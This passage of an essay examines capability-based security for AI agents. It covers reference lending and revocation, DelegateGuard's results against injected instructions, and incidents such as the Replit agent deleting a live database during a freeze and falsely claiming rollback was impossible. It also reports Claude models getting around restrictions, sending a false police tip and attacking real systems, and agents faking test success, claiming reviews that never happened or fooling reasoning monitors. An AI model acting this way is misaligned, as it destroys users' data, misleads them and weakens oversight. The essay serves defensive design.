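Planner:  lend item 1 to item 2 for 7-11 December    receives item 3
Booker:   item 7, freeTimes()                        Tuesday 10:00-12:00
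Booker:   item 7, book(Tuesday 10:00, 11:00, "Dentist")      succeeds
Planner:  item 3, revoke()
Booker:   item 7, freeTimes()                        fails: revoked
```

Because `lend` does two lookups, an agent can introduce two others only if it can already reach both. The planner needs a reference to the booking agent to send it anything, and a reference to the calendar to have something to send. If the planner could lend a calendar by writing its name, any agent that could guess the name could lend it too, and references would no longer limit access.

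Under this rule, a deceived planner can't lend the calendar to an agent missing from its table or lend a bank account it doesn't hold. It could still lend the calendar to the wrong agent among those it can reach, so the runtime, not the model, should supply the wrapper that limits what the borrower can do with the calendar. If the runtime also let the planner lend the unwrapped calendar, an attacker could use an email to trick it into doing so.

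Suppose the dentist's website contains an instruction to list everyone Alice is meeting this month. The booking agent may obey, but it can see only the free times in one week. It could still pass those on, or use its one booking on the wrong hour. If it lends item 7 to a third agent, the planner can cut off both agents with its switch, as Alice did with Bob and Ted.

The planner's model might fail to use the switch, so it is safer for the runtime to revoke the loan once the appointment is made or the subtask ends, much as PORTICO does with files. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping authority to the minimum for as long as a grant lasts. If the planner never revoked the loan, every call to `freeTimes` would still pass its check, long after the booking agent had stopped needing it.

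CapScope's coordinating agent can grant a helper permission to edit files even if it can't edit them itself, as long as the grant stays within the limit for the task. In this respect, CapScope's lending is looser than E's, where an object cannot pass on a reference it doesn't hold. A programmer could get a similar result in E by giving the coordinator a reference to a launcher that starts editing agents. The coordinator could then cause an edit without holding a reference to the file.

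### Permission for a stated purpose

*DelegateGuard* enforces similar limits with a central table of grants. Each grant lists its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the authority can be delegated. An agent can create a grant for a helper only if the new grant is no broader than its own and allows fewer further delegations. Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it.

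Purposes form a hierarchy. An agent with the purpose "summarise this contract" can give a helper the narrower purpose "format the summary". If the contract contains an instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address, the helper's request to send them fails, because neither the helper nor its parent agent has that address among its destinations.

Checking the purpose does little to block attacks, because an agent states the purpose of its own action and a deceived agent can state an acceptable one. In tests with such false statements, DelegateGuard stopped the attacks because the limits on data and destinations still applied. The purpose is more useful as a record of why somebody issued the grant.

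The researchers then let a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, work through 45 scenarios with injected instructions. Data leaked in 38 of them without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. DelegateGuard also allowed all 45 legitimate tasks. An ordinary list of permitted destinations would have stopped many of the same leaks, but it allowed all ten tests of two other kinds of violation, which DelegateGuard refused. In five of these tests, a helper acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

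All nine remaining leaks came from code reviews in which the agent put secret information in a comment it was supposed to post in a public repository. The paper proves that any monitor that ignores the content and amount of the data must allow this. When the agent may use a destination that outsiders can read, a harmless message and a secret one can have the same holder, purpose, operation, label and destination, so a monitor that allows the harmless message must also allow the secret one.

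References have the same limit. If the booking agent has seen Alice's medical history and may send the dentist a note, checking its references can't keep the history out of the note. Either the planner has to withhold the history from the agent, or the runtime has to inspect or restrict the note.

### Safe agents that are unsafe together

In the public-comment case, two permissions cause a leak that neither could cause alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes the general claim that two agents may reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it on its own.

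Spera uses "capability" to mean something a system can do, such as recognising speech or querying a database, not a reference that designates an object. Under a rule (*S*, *T*), a system with every ability in *S* also gains those in *T*. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains every ability that a system starting with *A* eventually has under the rules. *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from the forbidden set *F*.

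The proof needs three abilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, and one rule, that *u* and *v* together yield *f*. Only *f* is forbidden. An agent with only *u* or only *v* is safe, but combining an agent that has *u* with one that has *v* yields *f*, so the combination is unsafe.

This is correct and, as Spera acknowledges, deliberately minimal. Spera also concedes that the phenomenon is not mathematically new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained a step needing several abilities at once. Such rules are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them lead to harm.

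The argument carries over to references with two changes. Let *u* be a reference to Alice's private notes, *v* a reference to a public web page, and *f* the publication of the notes. One agent holds *u* and another holds *v*. First, Spera's model pools the abilities of any agents that somebody combines, but agents don't automatically pool their references. If no chain of references connects the two agents, neither can send the other anything, and the notes stay private. Second, if a channel does connect them, the agent holding *u* can read the notes and send the text without passing on its reference.

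Spera's model also assumes that a system never loses an ability, but a reference can stop working. If Alice revokes *u* before the first agent reads the notes, the combination never arises. If she revokes it afterwards, the agent may still have the text, and Spera's assumption is right for that text.

The theorem shows that approving agents one at a time is not enough once they can communicate. It doesn't show that every pair of safe agents is unsafe together, or that limiting references is pointless. The developer has to examine the whole connected group, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes doing for a company's agents before they run. Knowing which agents can reach each other reduces this work, because unconnected groups don't need to be checked together.

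Checking pairs of permissions may not be enough either. *Unsafe Only in Combination* studies the risk when an agent has untrusted text, private data and an outside channel at the same time. An assistant that answers Alice's mail needs both private data and an outside channel, so a developer can't ban that pair without breaking the assistant. The paper's system instead checks for the dangerous combination of all three when the agent makes a call, and changes the call in the way that least disrupts the task. In tests on three benchmarks, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

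## Harm by an agent that nobody has deceived

An agent can destroy or disclose something while working for the only person who has given it instructions. Most attacks on agents instead start with a stranger's text, much as Hardy's compiler did damage only after a user typed the wrong file name. When no hostile text or untrusted source is involved, training the model to resist such text or labeling where data came from does not prevent the harm.

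### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tested Replit's coding agent and described the experience on social media. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces a press account according to which he kept the app and its data on Replit and spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent changed the live system anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

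When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But as the technology news site The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and the company recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results, and that its false claim about rollback delayed the recovery.

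The outline of the case is well supported, but the cause is not. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for a project he had quickly put together to try out a tool.

The agent's credentials covered the live database, so it did not need to break into anything. According to UT Austin lecture slides on what appears to be the same case, the freeze existed only as words the model could ignore, and one credential gave access to both the development and the production database. All of that authority came from Lemkin, and no outsider is known to have influenced how the agent used it, so the agent was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

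Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Lemkin kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist (2025).

### Claude's unintended actions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes its Claude models exploiting software flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

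Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The report shows that this happens, but *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs.

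Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, which the website marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. In another case, which Anthropic confirmed later that month, a model working on an internal statistics project obtained Georgia vote totals that the state normally charges for. Nobody had asked it to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026).

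Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it is changing its training. Rijo reports that new blocking software stopped every case in the report in Anthropic's tests. Park's Korean summary of the report (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic doesn't rely on wording alone.

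### Confused, careless or self-directed

A confused deputy serves an outsider's purpose, whereas a careless agent pursues its assigned task but takes risks that its principal would not accept. A self-directed agent pursues its own goal against its instructions. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives protecting another model and steering a human coworker as examples of such goals.

A deleted database looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, investigators can rerun the task with something changed and see whether the agent still does the harm:

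| Change to the task | Confused deputy | Careless agent | Self-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the outsider's text | Harm should stop | No effect | No effect |
| State the prohibition or the danger more clearly | Harm may continue | Harm should become rarer | Harm may continue, perhaps less openly |
| Offer an easy, permitted way to finish | Harm may continue | Harm should become rarer | Harm may continue |

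Real agents don't always fit one column. Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 examined incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in setting up the test environment gave them access. Anthropic reran the models from various points in the records and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed. When the researchers added clues that the attack was not allowed, the model went ahead much less often, as a careless agent would.

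Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. Its actions still served the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. An agent that ignores a clear warning may therefore still be working on its principal's task.

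An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later conceded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements. In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Breunig (2026) notes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for good work. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" therefore shows very little about why it deleted the database.

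Concealment does not prove that an agent has a purpose of its own. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. It might have been hiding a purpose of its own, but it might equally have been trying to make an unfinished task look finished.

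Carelessness is the most likely explanation for the Replit deletion, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent had a goal beyond building the app. Nobody has published reruns that could test this explanation.

### What permissions cannot see

In *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective*, Jelmer Snoeck uses the Replit case to argue that permissions address the wrong question. Snoeck distinguishes the objective (what the principal originally asked for) from the intent (what the agent has decided to do at a particular step). A credential determines whether the agent may take that step, but it contains no information about the objective or the intent, so it cannot establish whether the step still serves the objective.

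Snoeck thinks this mattered less before agents, because an ordinary service keeps doing the same job for as long as its credential is valid. An agent changes its plans as it learns, so Snoeck wants the runtime to compare each new intent with the objective, most strictly where no person is watching.

Snoeck uses "capability" to mean a permission covering a class of actions, and narrow references answer part of the complaint. In one of the essay's examples, a personal assistant may read Snoeck's private messages to prepare for a meeting, while an assistant that summarises the team's week should read only public channels, although both have the same tools. A runtime can enforce that difference by giving the second assistant no reference to the private messages. But the argument still holds for any dangerous reference an agent needs, such as a reference to a live database, which the agent can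 use either to repair the database or to empty it.

The proposed comparison also needs a judge, and a model used as the judge can be misled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, so such checks are worth having, but not as the only defence.

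### Splitting up the power to destroy

The object-capability reply is that limiting what an agent can reach works whatever the agent's motive. An agent with no route to the live database cannot delete it, even if the agent has been deceived by a stranger, has misread an error message or wants to do damage. Building a front end mostly requires a development copy of the database, so Lemkin's agent could have had full control of the copy and no direct reference to the live data.

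Some changes must eventually reach the live database. The pseudocode shows one way to let the agent prepare them without being able to carry them out:

```
makeChangeDesk(live, backups):
    pending = empty, frozen = false, next = 1

    desk = an object with                     for the agent
        propose(script):
            pending[next] = script
            next = next + 1
            return next - 1

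    owner = an object with                    for Lemkin
        show(number):     return pending[number]
        apply(number):
            if frozen:                        fail
            backups.save(live)                if this fails: stop
            live.run(pending[number])
        restore():        live.replace(backups.latest())
        freeze():         frozen = true
        unfreeze():       frozen = false

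    return desk, owner
```

Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in a conversation, but here it is a setting that the agent cannot change. The agent also cannot alter a script after Lemkin has read it, because `desk` has no method for that.

A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the agent that can delete the data cannot also delete the backup. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

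Legitimate work sometimes requires the dangerous power to change live data. Suppose a new version of Lemkin's app stores first names and surnames separately. Somebody has to run a script that rewrites every live record, and a faulty script could destroy as much as the original deletion did. Merging duplicate contacts and repairing the live system during an outage carry the same risk. Lemkin could approve each script, but he was using the agent to avoid writing code and might not have understood the scripts. The automatic backup would protect him better, although restoring it discards everything entered since the last change, and it helps little with an error that nobody notices for weeks.

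A delay is sometimes better. The database could hide deleted records for a week, then erase them only if nobody had objected. That would work for removing duplicates but not for an urgent repair, and a person who had asked the company to erase their data would have to wait.

Separate credentials for the two databases would have prevented the loss without an object-capability system, and Replit's remedy does much the same. References are more useful for finer divisions of authority, such as an attenuated object that can add contacts but not remove them. Either kind of limit works only if somebody has set it up correctly. Anthropic believes its security incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

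### Harm within the limits

An agent can do harm with a reference it ought to have. If its job is to submit forms, it can send a false police tip with a reference to a single form. This resembles a value attack, except that there is no attacker. Similarly, Lemkin's agent could have filled the database with invented people even with an object that could only add contacts.

Small permitted actions can also add up to harm. An agent that may delete one record per call can remove 1,200 contacts in 1,200 calls. A wrapper that allows 20 deletions a day would stretch this to 60 days and give somebody time to notice, provided that one counter covers every reference the agent holds. But the wrapper does not distinguish important records from unimportant ones. Edits are even harder to limit this way. Breunig found that Claude silently changed several variables between experimental runs after an offhand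 remark, and that GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble. Written instructions on experimental method largely fixed the problem, which suggests carelessness, though this is one person's experience. Breunig also notes that such agents produce more work than their users could review.

An agent on the open internet can gain authority after it starts. In the Georgia case, the access came from the outside website, not Anthropic, so an inventory of the references the model held at the start would not have included it. In Miller's terms, the website introduced the model to something new, and any site an agent can reach may do the same.

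An agent may also influence a person who holds more authority than it does. Lemkin could have restored his database with Replit's rollback feature, but the agent told him that this was impossible. In this case, Lemkin was the deputy and the agent was the outsider. Withholding references cannot prevent this, because an agent must be able to report to the person it works for. The UT Austin slides recommend keeping a record of each action's effects, checked against the actual state of the system, so that the agent's account is not the only one. Replit could have shown Lemkin the available backups on a page that the agent could not edit. Approvals need to be checked in the same way, since some of the agents in Zhang's sessions falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.
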